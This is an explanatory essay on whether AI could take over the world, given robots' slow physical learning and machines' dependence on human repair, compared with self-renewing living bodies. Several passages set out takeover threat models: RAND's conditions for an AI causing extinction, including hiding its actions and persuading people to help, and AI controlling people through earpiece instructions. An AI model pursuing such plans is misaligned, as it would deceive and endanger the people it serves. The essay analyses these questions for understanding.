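# Could AI dominate the world, given how slowly machines learn from physical experience and how well living bodies last?

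## What the question asks and the terms it needs

In an AI-dominated world, artificial intelligence (AI) systems, not people, decide how resources and force are used, whether or not people still exist or work there. Engineers, philosophers and forecasters disagree about whether such a world could come about. Part of their disagreement is about how quickly a machine can learn to act in the physical world and how long it keeps working there.

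Suppose a plague killed every human being tomorrow and left every machine intact. Data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI systems run, would not all stop at once. They often have a backup generator on site (Practical Engineering, 2022), which could keep them running after the public grid failed until the fuel ran out, with nobody to deliver more. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that people run the power plants and make many of the replacements for the countless grid parts that can break. It adds that the specialised chips that run AI last about five to seven years, and that new ones come from a supply chain with only a few key firms at each step, whose engineers carry much of the necessary knowledge in their heads. Most data centres would therefore stop when the grid and then the fuel gave out, and any with a longer-lasting source of power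 would run only until their parts failed.

People disagree about whether AI could carry on alone if the plague came ten or fifty years from now. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks it more likely than not that AI could do so within ten years, while Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, gives a median estimate of fifty.

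One doubt about AI dominance is that a machine that learns by acting can gather experience only as fast as events happen, so AI would gain practical skill slowly however fast it could think. Another is that machines wear out and need outside repair, while living bodies heal, have spare capacity and reproduce. The reply to both doubts is that robots can pool what they learn, simulation and reasoning can replace many physical trials, and automated industry can maintain and replace its own parts.

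In *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008), the writer Kevin Kelly coined the title word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He objected that experiments take calendar time, since a cell's metabolism doesn't speed up for a smarter observer. Robohub's *Worried about AI taking over the world?* argues that a toddler can learn from watching someone solve a problem once, while an AI system needs a great many tries. Needing slow trials and needing many trials are separate problems, and solving one may not solve the other.

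On durability, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier remarked in Scientific American's *System Crashes Will Forestall the Robot Apocalypse* that the time between computer failures had hardly changed in forty years, so a conquered humanity would only need to wait for the next crash. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* reports Lee's argument that robots able to build, fix and supply all the world's machines would be extremely complex themselves and would need still more robots to service them, and so on without end. Lee held that life avoided this regress because it began with the cell, a fairly simple unit that copies itself.

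### What people mean by an AI takeover

"AI could take over the world" may mean that AI could destroy humanity, control the world while people go on living and working in it, or carry on without people. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Doubts based on how slowly machines learn from physical experience and how well living bodies last count much more against some of these claims than others.

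Destruction seems to need the least from machines. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, wrote that his team judged it very hard but not impossible for an AI to kill everyone if it tried. The AI would need to aim for extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep operating without human support. Vermeer includes the last requirement because society would begin to collapse before everyone was dead, and the AI would have to take further action to kill the remaining people.

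AI Impacts relates the two claims differently. An AI could kill everyone at once and then fail for lack of electricity and spare parts, so both sides would lose. An AI with long-term goals would have good reason to avoid that outcome. One without such goals might not care, but AI Impacts points out that it would also have less reason to seek power or to kill.

The doubt about durability hardly applies to destruction by a fast-spreading pathogen, except for the work of reaching communities that had isolated themselves. It matters much more for another method Vermeer's team considered, heating the planet with a few hundred megatons of powerful greenhouse gases, because chemical plants would have to keep running long enough to make them. The doubt about learning applies when somebody has to test a new weapon. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025)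 replies to Vermeer that once people had lost control they would probably not regain it, so an AI could then take as long as it liked to carry out its plans.

AI would dominate the world if it controlled it, even if it still depended on people. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over and stay firmly in control while relying on people for key physical tasks. Lee, who is much more sceptical about robots, describes a society in which an AI model makes all the high-level decisions and people wear cameras and follow exact instructions given through earpieces. He thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he doubts that people would put up with it. AI may not need superhuman intelligence either. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* that AI systems with roughly human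 abilities could come to outnumber people and command more resources. As long as people kept working, they would supply the manual skill that robots lack and repair the machines, so machines' slow physical learning and lesser durability would be much weaker objections to this kind of AI domination.

Both doubts apply in full to the claim that AI could carry on alone, because machines would have to do every repair and supply every manual skill. Better hardware would not solve the problem, as AI Impacts notes, because most people have hands good enough for any trade and still have to learn it. An AI that had never run a chip factory would be relying on untested skills for its future, and testing them beforehand would make the AI much easier to detect. Being able to carry on alone would not amount to control, since an industry that could run without people might still take orders from them.

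### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra proposed her definition of self-sufficient AI in a January 2026 post, partly because "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people across most mental work, had become too vague to forecast. Her definition covers a set of AI systems and the physical infrastructure that supports them: the chips they run on, the industry that produces and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. Together these count as self-sufficient if the AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after the sudden death of every human.

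That makes deployment matter as well as capability. An AI system might be able to run the world's power plants through robots and still fail the plague test, because people still built and maintained the plants and too few robots existed when the plague struck. Cotra allows that the AI might find a creative way out, but she still counts the dependence on deployment as an advantage of her definition. Once AI can handle every part of its own production, she expects AI companies, chip factories and the makers of factory equipment to race to automate, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Someone who expects a much longer delay disagrees with her about the future, and the definition makes that disagreement explicit.

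To avoid powering down, the AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace their power supply, their buildings and the machines inside them, much as a body continually renews itself. They would also have to multiply. Cotra supposes that they might start by shrinking their own models so that more copies fit on the same hardware. When those savings ran out, they would need more hardware, which means mining pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips, and building data centres and power sources. To grow over many orders of magnitude, they would also have to find new materials and energy as the old ones ran short, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and guard against disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

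Maintaining a stock of chips is closer to expanding it than it may seem. If a chip lasts five to seven years, a stable stock loses between a seventh and a fifth of its chips each year. The AI systems would have to manufacture that many replacements annually, so maintaining the stock beyond the first few years would require working mines and chip factories. The stock would grow if those factories made more chips than were lost.

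Cotra doesn't expect a clear moment when AI becomes self-sufficient. For a time, people might still do occasional tasks in a heavily automated industry, and nobody would be sure how hard those people were to replace. She also treats full self-sufficiency as a late milestone. Forecasters can define weaker versions of it by letting some number of people survive and specifying how much expertise they have.

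### Embodied AI and how robots learn

Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts through a physical body, such as a robot or a vehicle. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a congress of automotive engineers, gives driverless cars, warehouse robots and drones that inspect infrastructure as examples. It distinguishes embodied AI from traditional automation, which often follows a fixed sequence in a structured setting. A robot arm that notices a misplaced part and changes its grip is closer to embodied AI than one that welds the same seam all day. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and Barez, 2025) contrasts it with virtual AI, which lacks a body with which to learn from the physical world and act in it. A chatbot is virtual in this sense, although it runs on physical computers that people or robots have to maintain.

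Robots learn skills in ways that roughly resemble how people do. In *π*0.6* (2025), an account of one of its models, the robotics company Physical Intelligence compares the process to learning to assemble boxes. A teacher shows you how, then corrects your mistakes when you try it yourself, and then you practise.

Imitation learning is learning from a teacher's example. Typically, a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the sensor readings and the movements the person commands. A neural network then learns to produce similar movements from similar sensor readings, a method known as behavioural cloning. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on a software library for robot learning, says imitation learning is attractive in practice because engineers do not have to express success as a numerical reward and the robot faces fewer of the risks of exploring. Developers also use it to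 build robot foundation models, which are large models trained on varied physical data that engineers then adapt to many robots and tasks. However, somebody has to provide the demonstrations, and according to Physical Intelligence, there is a limit to how much a learner can gain from instruction.

Practice corresponds to reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. The robot attempts something, a reward signal scores the result, and a learning program adjusts the robot's policy, the rule that turns sensor readings into movements, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the notation that *LeRobot* uses, with the sum written out, the program looks for the policy π that maximises

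J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T]

Here r₀ is the reward at the start, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on to the final step T. The discount γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. E is the average over all the ways events might unfold under that policy. Nobody knows this average in advance, so the program has to estimate it from trials. A trial on a physical robot lasts as long as the task, and one body gathers one hour of physical experience per hour. This limit, called the real-time limit, is the basis for the doubt about learning.

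Simulation moves the practice into a computer. A program calculates how a virtual robot would move and what its sensors would register, and with enough computing power it can run many copies at once, faster than real time. A skill learned this way may work less well on a physical robot, a loss of performance that engineers call the simulation-to-reality gap. Li and colleagues give a simple example in which a model trained on simulated 1080p images will fail if the real camera delivers only 800 by 600 pixels. In The Technium, Kelly granted that simulations of atoms or cells could run many times faster than the real processes, but held that checking the simulations against those processes would still take calendar time.

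### Robustness, redundancy and time between failures

Robustness is the ability of a system to keep working when parts fail or surroundings change. The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano defined it as a property that lets a system "maintain its functions against external perturbations" (quoted in *Threshold-dominated regulation hides genetic variation in gene expression networks*). He distinguished it from stability, which means staying in the same state. A data centre that switches from the grid to its generator has changed state but kept its function, so it is robust in his sense. *Origin of cancer* (2026) extends the definition to disturbances from inside the system. It also reports Kitano's view that living things achieve robustness through redundancy, modular structure and several kinds of feedback loop.

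Engineers define redundancy slightly more broadly than having spare copies. Electropedia's *redundancy* (2015), an entry in the international vocabulary of electrical engineering, defines it as "provision of more than one means for performing a function", and adds that designers can make the extra means deliberately different from the original. This can make them less likely to fail together. If each of two pumps is out of action 1% of the time, and their faults are independent, both are out together only 0.01% of the time. But two identical pumps with the same faulty seal, or two generators that draw on one fuel tank, can stop together in what engineers call a common-mode failure, which removes most of the advantage.

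Mean time between failures (MTBF) measures reliability. *Mean Time Between Failures*, published by IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, defines it as total operating time divided by the number of failures. If ten robots run for 500 hours each and break down four times between them, their MTBF is 5,000 ÷ 4, or 1,250 hours. MTBF does not directly measure how long a machine will last, although people often read it that way. When failures arrive at a constant rate, the chance that a machine runs for a time t without failing is e^(−t/MTBF), so the chance that it runs for one full MTBF without failing is only about 37%. The rate is constant only in the middle of a product's life, after early defects have shown up and before wear sets in. Without redundancy, MTBF falls as the number of essential parts rises, so a machine with a thousand such parts, each with an MTBF of 100,000 hours,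 will fail about every 100 hours.

Electropedia's *mean operating time between failures* (2015), or MTBF, applies only to items that can be repaired. For other items, engineers use the mean time to failure, which measures the time to the first breakdown. In the plague case, many machines would move from the first group to the second once people died, because only people know how to repair them. MTBF also leaves out how long each repair takes, which engineers record separately as mean time to repair.

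## The case that the physical world limits how fast machines can learn

Written out as an argument, the doubt about learning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Competence in the physical world needs physical experience.
2. One body gathers that experience no faster than real time.
3. Machines need more experience than people do to learn the same skill.
4. So embodied AI learns no faster than people, and probably more slowly.

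The real-time limit is the least controversial part of the argument, but it applies to people too. If a person and a robot each need 100 hours of practice to learn to lay bricks, neither can finish sooner. A robot that needs 1,000 hours will take ten times as long as the person, and one that needs only ten hours will learn faster than the person despite the limit. So to conclude from the limit that machines learn "no faster" than people, we must also assume that they need at least as much experience. To conclude that they learn "more slowly", we must assume that they need more.

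"No faster" also refers to hours of practice, not calendar time. A robot that practised day and night would complete its 100 hours in just over four days, while a person who practised eight hours a day would take twelve and a half. The argument compares one robot with one person, so it doesn't cover what many robots could learn by pooling their experience.

A robot often gets less than an hour of experience from an hour of work. In an article for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, Radcliffe and Green (2026) report the roboticist Brendan Tidd's point that physical tasks have no easy reset, because each attempt changes the conditions for the next. If a robot spends two minutes trying to crack an egg, and someone then spends three minutes cleaning up and fetching another, the robot gets only 24 minutes of practice per hour. A chess program playing against itself can start a new game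 immediately.

The best evidence that physical competence needs physical experience is what AI systems have failed to learn from reading. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) remarked that language models could solve problems at the gold-medal level of the International Mathematical Olympiad but could not write down the answer with a pencil. The paradox, which the roboticist Hans Moravec described more than thirty years ago, is that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and the reverse. This evidence shows that reading has not been enough so far, but not that it never could be.

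### Experiments that take calendar time

In The Technium, Kelly predicted that not much would happen the day after an AI smarter than any person appeared. He wrote "Thinkism" to argue against a story in which such an AI absorbs the internet's unused computing power within hours, works out how artificial proteins fold in a few more, and emails rush orders to laboratories. Two days later, a courier delivers the proteins, which assemble themselves into a tiny device that can build more advanced ones.

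His reason was that experiments take calendar time. He extended this argument from cells to particle physics, where he thought that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider. On this view, AI would have to be embodied to be useful, and the physical world would often limit how fast it could innovate.

Kelly still expected AI to speed up science and to ask questions that no person would ask. In a later essay for The Technium, he described intelligence as only one factor in progress. His argument counts against a takeover that depends on inventing new physical technology within days, but much less against one that unfolds over decades or uses existing weapons and factories.

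Some people who expect far more from AI than Kelly does also accept the limit. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works ten to a hundred times faster than a person. He still lists five things that would hold it back: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Cells and animals run at a fixed speed, hardware takes time to build and test, and many experiments must be done in sequence because each depends on the result of the last. Amodei concludes that a project such as curing cancer may take a minimum amount of time that more intelligence cannot reduce. He adds in a footnote that the physical world will also limit how fast AI itself learns, whether developers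 retrain the model or it learns during a task.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which bears the name of the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the gain from speeding up only part of a job:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that can be sped up, N is how many times faster that work becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes.

Suppose a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on the road. If travel becomes ten times faster, the two hours shrink to twelve minutes, and the trip takes an hour and twelve minutes. In the formula, p is 2/3 and N is 10, so S is 1 / (1/3 + 1/15), or 2.5. Even instant travel would leave the hour in the shop, so the trip can't become more than three times faster.

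Kelly's point about cells has the same structure. An experiment might take three weeks to grow the cells and one week to plan the work and analyse the results. An AI that did the planning and analysis a thousand times faster would cut that one week to about ten minutes. The cells would still take three weeks to grow, so the whole experiment would go only a third faster.

The formula also shows how hard large speed-ups are to achieve. Suppose an AI thinks a hundred times faster than the people it replaces, which is the top of Amodei's range. A project made of serial steps can then go ten times faster only if the steps the AI cannot hurry took up no more than about 9% of the original time, and a hundred times faster only if there were no such steps.

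Amodei nevertheless expects AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, and not only because it would think faster. He thinks many discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. He also expects AI to change the experiments themselves, for example by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. Amdahl's law treats the slow part of the job as fixed, but better experiments might shorten it.

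Even so, Amodei thinks some delay is unavoidable, because experiments take time and scientists must repeat and revise them a certain number of times to learn what logic cannot tell them. He is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one, even though the first would need a yearly rate at least as high. If a project needs two years of unavoidable waiting, a ten-year programme can finish it and run any number of other projects at the same time, while a one-year programme cannot finish it at all. Trials that must happen one after another therefore set a minimum time for a given result, but they don't limit how much AI could eventually achieve.

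### The 100,000-year data gap

None of this shows that machines need more experience than people. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure how much a robot would need. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images that developers use to train large models. As a check on the figure for text, somebody who read 250 words a minute, day and night, would get through about 130 million words a year, or 13 trillion in 100,000 years, and developers train language models on trillions of words.

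To learn, a robot needs video paired with the commands that moved its motors, and the internet holds almost none. Developers can collect it by having people operate robots remotely, repeating a task such as folding a towel. Goldberg put the largest such data set at about one year of experience, which many people and robots working in parallel had collected in less than a year. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would be ready in 100,000 years. In an interview in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he said that eight hours of this work yield just eight more hours of data.

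The 100,000 years measure an amount of data, not the time needed to collect it. If developers collect data ten times faster, the wait falls to a tenth, and collection has already sped up. According to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, the company Scale AI gathered more than 100,000 hours of data, over eleven years' worth, within one year. Goldberg expects general-purpose robots to become common eventually, and told The Robot Report's readers only that they would not arrive within two, five or even ten years.

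We also don't know whether a robot needs as much data as a language model. Goldberg thinks it needs more. He explained on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that language is one-dimensional, a string of words from a vocabulary of perhaps 20,000. An object in space has six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for orientation, and a hand with fingers has about twenty. The number of possible configurations grows exponentially with the degrees of freedom, so a learner would need vast numbers of examples to cover them.

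The number of possibilities alone doesn't show that machines learn more slowly from the physical world than from language, however. If each of a hand's twenty degrees of freedom had ten settings, the hand could have 10²⁰ poses. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about thirty times as many strings of just five words. Nobody could sample every pose or every string, but language models still succeed because most strings never occur and the rest follow patterns. Tidd seems to explain the difference better by arguing that language has much more structure than the physical world, so a learner can infer more from each example.

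Goldberg compares robots with language models, but the argument depends on how machines compare with people. A human hand is at least as complicated to control as a robot's. Goldberg's figure for language models is what suggests that machines need more experience than people. A language model trains on text that would take a person 100,000 years to read, yet children speak fluently within a few years. If machines learn movement as inefficiently as they learn language, robots will need far more practice than people do.

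That is an inference from words to movements, and Goldberg's figures include no test of a robot and a person on the same task. It also ignores the head start people may have from millions of years of evolution, which shaped their senses and reactions. And machines may become more efficient learners. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that language models can already learn some new tasks from a few examples in a prompt, though only a limited set. In her conversation with Lee, Cotra expected AI to become much better at learning from little data within ten years. If she is right, the case that machines learn "more slowly" would weaken, even though the real-time limit would stay the same.

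### Why Goldberg trusts neither simulation nor video

Simulation and internet video could in principle supply the missing data without a robot. Goldberg accepts that simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but he doesn't trust it for manipulation, the handling of objects. Success there depends on changing contacts between surfaces, small deformations of materials, and friction that varies with microscopic roughness, all of which are very hard to measure and model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water, so a simulation can look realistic and still teach the robot the wrong movement. Whether better simulators can overcome this is disputed.

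Video is flat, but a robot needs to know how the fingers and the object moved in three dimensions. Programs can track hands in a video only approximately, with errors too large for reliable learning, and Goldberg doesn't expect anyone to solve this in the foreseeable future. Even if somebody did, YouTube holds only about 35,000 years of video by his estimate, about a third of 100,000 years. It includes many scenes of people cooking, stacking cups and folding laundry, but most of it doesn't show hands at work.

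Goldberg proposes putting robots to work before they are general-purpose and letting them gather data on the job. To make them reliable enough to sell, he would combine learned models with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, in which separate modules use geometry and physics and engineers can test and replace each one independently. A working robot then collects data that improves its performance and helps it learn related skills, which brings in more work and more data. He calls this a data flywheel. His examples are Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, and Ambi Robotics, a maker of package-sorting machines that he co-founded.

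Ambi's machines collected 22 years' worth of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. The largest teleoperated data set Goldberg mentions has only one year's worth, but Ambi's data covers a narrow range of movements. A machine still drops a package a few times an hour, and a person steps in. Working robots can therefore collect plenty of data, but someone still has to show that skill at sorting parcels helps a robot repair a pump. Goldberg reports one transfer of skill, from sorting packages to stacking them.

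Roboticists disagree about how much of this engineering they will need. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a field divided over how to build capable robots, and a formal debate at a 2025 conference on whether data would solve robotics. In *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), an interview with Jim Euchner, Goldberg again blamed slow progress on the shortage of real-world data, especially for dexterous work.

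### From 99% to 99.99%

Waymo's experience also shows how long the last stage of learning can take. In Cotra and Lee's conversation, Lee recalled that ten years earlier the company's software had handled 99% of cases correctly. People had thought they could extrapolate to 99.99%, but it turned out to be very hard to predict how long that would take. Lee's percentages are round numbers from memory, not Waymo's measurements, but they help explain the difficulty, because going from 99% to 99.99% means cutting failures from one in 100 cases to one in 10,000.

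The real-time limit matters most near the end of development, when the failures engineers learn from have become rare. Suppose a car meets one situation a minute that its software must handle. Engineers will see ten failures in about 17 hours of driving if the software handles 99% of situations, but they will have to wait almost 70 days if it handles 99.99%. Testing slows by the same factor of 100. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 100, engineers need about 300 situations in a row without a failure, and for one in 10,000 they need about 30,000.

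Narayanan and Kapoor contrast driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess better than any person by playing against itself for a few hours. They see a similar loop in both. Better driving software let cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software. But the loop took more than two decades for cars, because safety limited how much developers could expand testing in each round. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays elsewhere. Much of what an organisation knows is practical know-how that nobody has written down, so AI may have to learn on the job in each industry and sometimes in each firm. Some knowledge also requires experiments on people, as in drug testing, and they argue that societies will not and should not let AI developers expand those quickly.

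A good part of this delay comes from caution rather than physics. A company indifferent to pedestrian deaths could have put many more cars on the road much earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can and should stay in control of AI, so it makes sense for them to count caution as a lasting limit, but nothing guarantees that caution would last in an AI-dominated world. Amodei makes a similar distinction when he writes that an AI with good values would not want to break laws or harm people to go faster. An AI without good values would still have reasons to be careful, since reckless trials also wreck robots and factories, and it would still have to wait for rare events. But a prediction of how fast it would learn, if based on the twenty years of driverless cars, should exclude the time spent on keeping people safe.

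They should also subtract the time that had nothing to do with learning. Lee's other example is Starship, whose small delivery robots he saw driving around a university campus six years before the conversation. They seemed to work well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee doubts that a major technical breakthrough was missing and suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profit margins held them back. Even now that Waymo's technology works, he expects the company to need years to build enough cars and get permission to run them. These delays affect how soon robots spread, but they are weak evidence about how fast robots learn.

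### How much people have already recorded

Physical competence may require physical experience, but an AI could learn from experience that people have already recorded. People have spent centuries writing down what happens when they heat, cut, mix and drop things, and an AI can read in weeks what took them generations to find out. If those records contain most of the knowledge it needs, it has to learn only the rest in real time.

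Amodei's best example is CRISPR, a gene-editing technique. Biologists had known about CRISPR as part of the immune system of bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used to edit genes in general. He infers that somebody clever enough could make hundreds of discoveries by connecting what people already know. He also cites AlphaFold, an AI system that predicted the shapes of proteins much better than decades of careful physical modelling had. AlphaFold is awkward for Kelly, since working out how proteins fold was an early step in the story he set out to refute.

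Roboticists make a similar argument. Smart Industry's *Robotics isn't having its ChatGPT moment just yet* claims that hundreds of millions of videos already contain the physics that robots need, and that some companies that train on video first are getting results with ten hours of demonstrations instead of 100,000. The article offers this as opinion and acknowledges that engineers have not yet solved how to turn video predictions into action in real time.

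Kelly anticipated the objection in The Technium, where he wrote that no intelligence could work out how the human body works by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it, and that no AI could think through every past fission experiment and produce working nuclear fusion in a day. The literature contains answers to the questions that earlier scientists asked, with the instruments they had. He would probably say that a clever reader might have thought of gene editing sooner, but somebody still had to test it in living cells and make it edit the wrong gene less often. He could add that AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

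This answer is more convincing for new science than for ordinary skills. No commercial fusion plant exists, so there are no operating records to learn from, but millions of people know how to wire a house, and some of them have filmed it. The record of such work mainly lacks the exact movements of the fingers and the feel of the material, which Goldberg finds missing in video. A robot would have to learn these through its own practice. If that took ten hours after it had watched the videos, it would learn faster than any apprentice, but if it took 100,000 hours, a single robot would have to practise day and night for more than eleven years.

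## The case that living bodies are sturdier than machines

Even a robot that had learned every trade would have to stay in working order. People who doubt that machines could do this without human help often compare them with the human body, which lasts for decades although its parts are mostly short-lived. The cells that line the gut typically survive for less than a week, while a steel bracket may outlast the person who installed it. The body outlives its cells because it keeps making new ones from food.

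### How a body renews and mends itself

Renewal starts with proteins, the molecules that do most of a cell's work. Oxidation damages some of them and others fold into the wrong shape, so cells constantly break proteins down and build new ones, according to *Current Concepts and Unresolved Questions in Dietary Protein Requirements and Supplements*. Schutz (2011), in *Protein Turnover, Ureagenesis and Gluconeogenesis*, puts this turnover at 300 to 400 grams of protein a day, although people eat only 50 to 80 grams. The body makes up the difference by reusing amino acids, the building blocks of the old proteins, with very little loss.

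Computers have something similar in error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits with the data and uses them to find and reverse small errors. This restores the data but doesn't repair the hardware, so a worn transistor stays worn no matter how often the computer corrects the bit stored in it.

The body also replaces whole cells. Sender and Milo (2021), in *The distribution of cellular turnover in the human body*, estimated that a person replaces about 80 grams of cells a day, give or take 20. That is about 330 billion of the body's 30 trillion cells, or roughly 1%. Mark Fischetti, then a senior editor at Scientific American, pointed out that at this rate the body takes 80 to 100 days to replace as many cells as it contains.

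This average is a little misleading, because blood and gut cells account for nearly all the turnover. Fat and muscle cells, which make up about 72% of the body's cell mass, last much longer, with fat cells averaging about 12 years and muscle cells about 50. UVA School of Medicine's *The Distribution of Cellular Turnover in the Human Body* (2021) reports that heart and brain cells may last a lifetime, although their components still change. *Importance of Energy, Dietary Protein Sources, and Amino Acid Composition* reports that the heart typically renews its proteins every 30 days. An old heart cell may therefore contain few old proteins.

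The nearest machine equivalent to the body replacing its cells is a technician replacing a failed server. This can be quicker than growing new tissue, and the new server may be better than the old one. But the server comes from a distant factory, and the technician isn't part of the machine. The body's replacements come from progenitor cells already in the tissue, which can divide and mature into the kind of cell the tissue needs.

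Living bodies can also repair themselves after an injury. When you cut a finger, the blood clots within minutes, and white blood cells arrive to clear away bacteria and debris. Skin cells at the edges then divide and spread across the gap, while cells underneath lay down collagen, a tough protein that they rearrange over the following months. Nobody has to diagnose the fault or order a part, and you can use the rest of your hand while the cut heals. A self-sealing tyre can also close a small hole without help, but its sealant eventually runs out and can't repair torn cords inside the rubber.

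The body also heals some tissues poorly. According to *Biomolecular Basis of Life*, heart muscle cells and neurons don't take part in normal cell turnover. Survival depends most on these cells. After a heart attack, the body patches the damage with scar tissue that can't contract.

### Spare organs and overlapping functions

Some organs come in pairs. A healthy person can donate a kidney because the other one can do enough of the work, and it then enlarges to do more.

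Aircraft designers provide spare capacity in much the same way. *The power of aircraft hydraulic redundancy systems*, from the lubrication engineers' society STLE, describes a Qantas Airbus that lost the fluid from one hydraulic circuit when flying debris cut a line in the wing. The plane returned safely to Singapore on its backup systems. For the length of a flight, a machine can survive the loss of a vital part about as well as a body can. But the remaining hydraulic circuits do not grow to make up for the one that failed, so the aircraft had less in reserve until engineers repaired it.

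Bodies also rely on degeneracy, in which structurally different parts can do the same job. Edelman and Gally (2001) argued in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* that it occurs throughout biology, from genes and cells to whole populations. Cells can make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their activity, through glycolysis, which needs no oxygen, or through oxidative phosphorylation, which requires it. They can also process glucose through glycolysis or the pentose phosphate pathway. Whitacre (2010) notes in *Degeneracy* that these two pathways can substitute for each other if necessary, although their overall effects differ.

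Degeneracy protects against common-mode failures because different parts are less likely to share a weakness. It also lets spare capacity in one function relieve a shortage in another, even if no single part can do both, which Whitacre explains with a simple model. Suppose that in a restaurant Ann can cook or wash up, Bob can wash up or serve, and Cat can serve or take payments. If customers are queuing to pay and the kitchen is quiet, Ann can move to washing up, Bob to serving and Cat to the till. If each person could do only one job, the restaurant would need a spare worker for every job.

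Whitacre credits Edelman and Gally with observing that planned systems lack parts with several overlapping functions. Engineers usually give each part one job, so that they can trace causes and effects, and they add backups that behave predictably. This is truer of pumps than of computers. A general-purpose server can run almost any program, and a robot with hands could in principle do many jobs, so a fleet of them could shift work around much as the restaurant does. Machines are weakest here in their specialised parts, since idle servers can't replace a broken cooling pump. Whitacre acknowledges that nobody knows how much of biological robustness comes from degeneracy.

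### Feedback, fuel and reproduction

*Biological robustness* (Kitano, 2004) names four sources of robustness: control, alternative mechanisms, modularity and decoupling. Control works chiefly through feedback. When blood sugar rises, the pancreas releases more insulin, which makes cells take up sugar, and as the level falls, the pancreas releases less. Alternative mechanisms include both spare copies of a part and different parts that can do the same job, which is called degeneracy. Modularity divides a system into units so that damage in one is less likely to spread. Decoupling keeps small-scale variation, such as a mutation, from disturbing large-scale functions.

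In *Towards a theory of biological robustness* (2007), Kitano gives the strength of this effect for a simple feedback circuit:

S = 1 / (1 + G)

Here G is the gain, which measures how strongly the circuit responds to a change, and S is the share of a steady disturbance that remains. A gain of 9 reduces the disturbance to a tenth of its original size.

Machines can also adjust well to changing demands. Kitano says organisms and sophisticated engineering systems share the same principles of robustness, and a data centre's cooling system applies them when it speeds up the fans as the servers get hotter. But the fans can't go beyond their top speed, whereas a body can also rebuild itself to suit the demand, as when people who move to high altitude make more red blood cells.

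People can get energy from rice, fish, potatoes or nuts, because digestion turns them all into a small set of fuels. The body stores some of this energy as glycogen and fat, and it can break down muscle during starvation, so a well-fed adult can survive for weeks without food. An electricity grid is similarly flexible, since it can run on coal, gas, wind or sunlight, but an individual machine is much less so. It needs current at the right voltage, from equipment that people maintain. Lee describes a robot prototype whose battery lasts an hour or two.

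The biggest difference is in reproduction. A bacterium is a single cell that can copy itself using simple nutrients, and a woman can build a new human body out of food, water and air. The child then needs years of care, but the parents don't need a factory. Machines come closest with robots that assemble robots and 3D printers that print some of the parts for another printer. Both still need motors and chips from elsewhere, and making chips takes an entire industry.

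*Modelling the Threat from AI* (Hossaini, 2025) contrasts bacteria, which process energy for themselves, with viruses, which are inert outside living cells and can reproduce only inside them. Today's machines are more like viruses, because they depend on human industry as viruses depend on cells.

### Fix, Lanier and Lee on why machines would fail

Blair Fix, who writes the blog Economics from the Top Down, argued in 2023 that people who fear a machine takeover forget to ask what the AI would eat for breakfast. He says evolution rewards competence at surviving and reproducing, whether or not an organism understands how it does them. You can digest breakfast without knowing any biochemistry, because billions of years of trial and error have shaped your metabolism. Machines that do mathematics or play chess reproduce the abilities people are conscious of and leave out the ones that keep people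 alive. People design the machines' metabolism, he writes, and "spoon feed them energy". He gives ChatGPT's intelligence "a few seconds at best" if people stop powering and repairing its servers.

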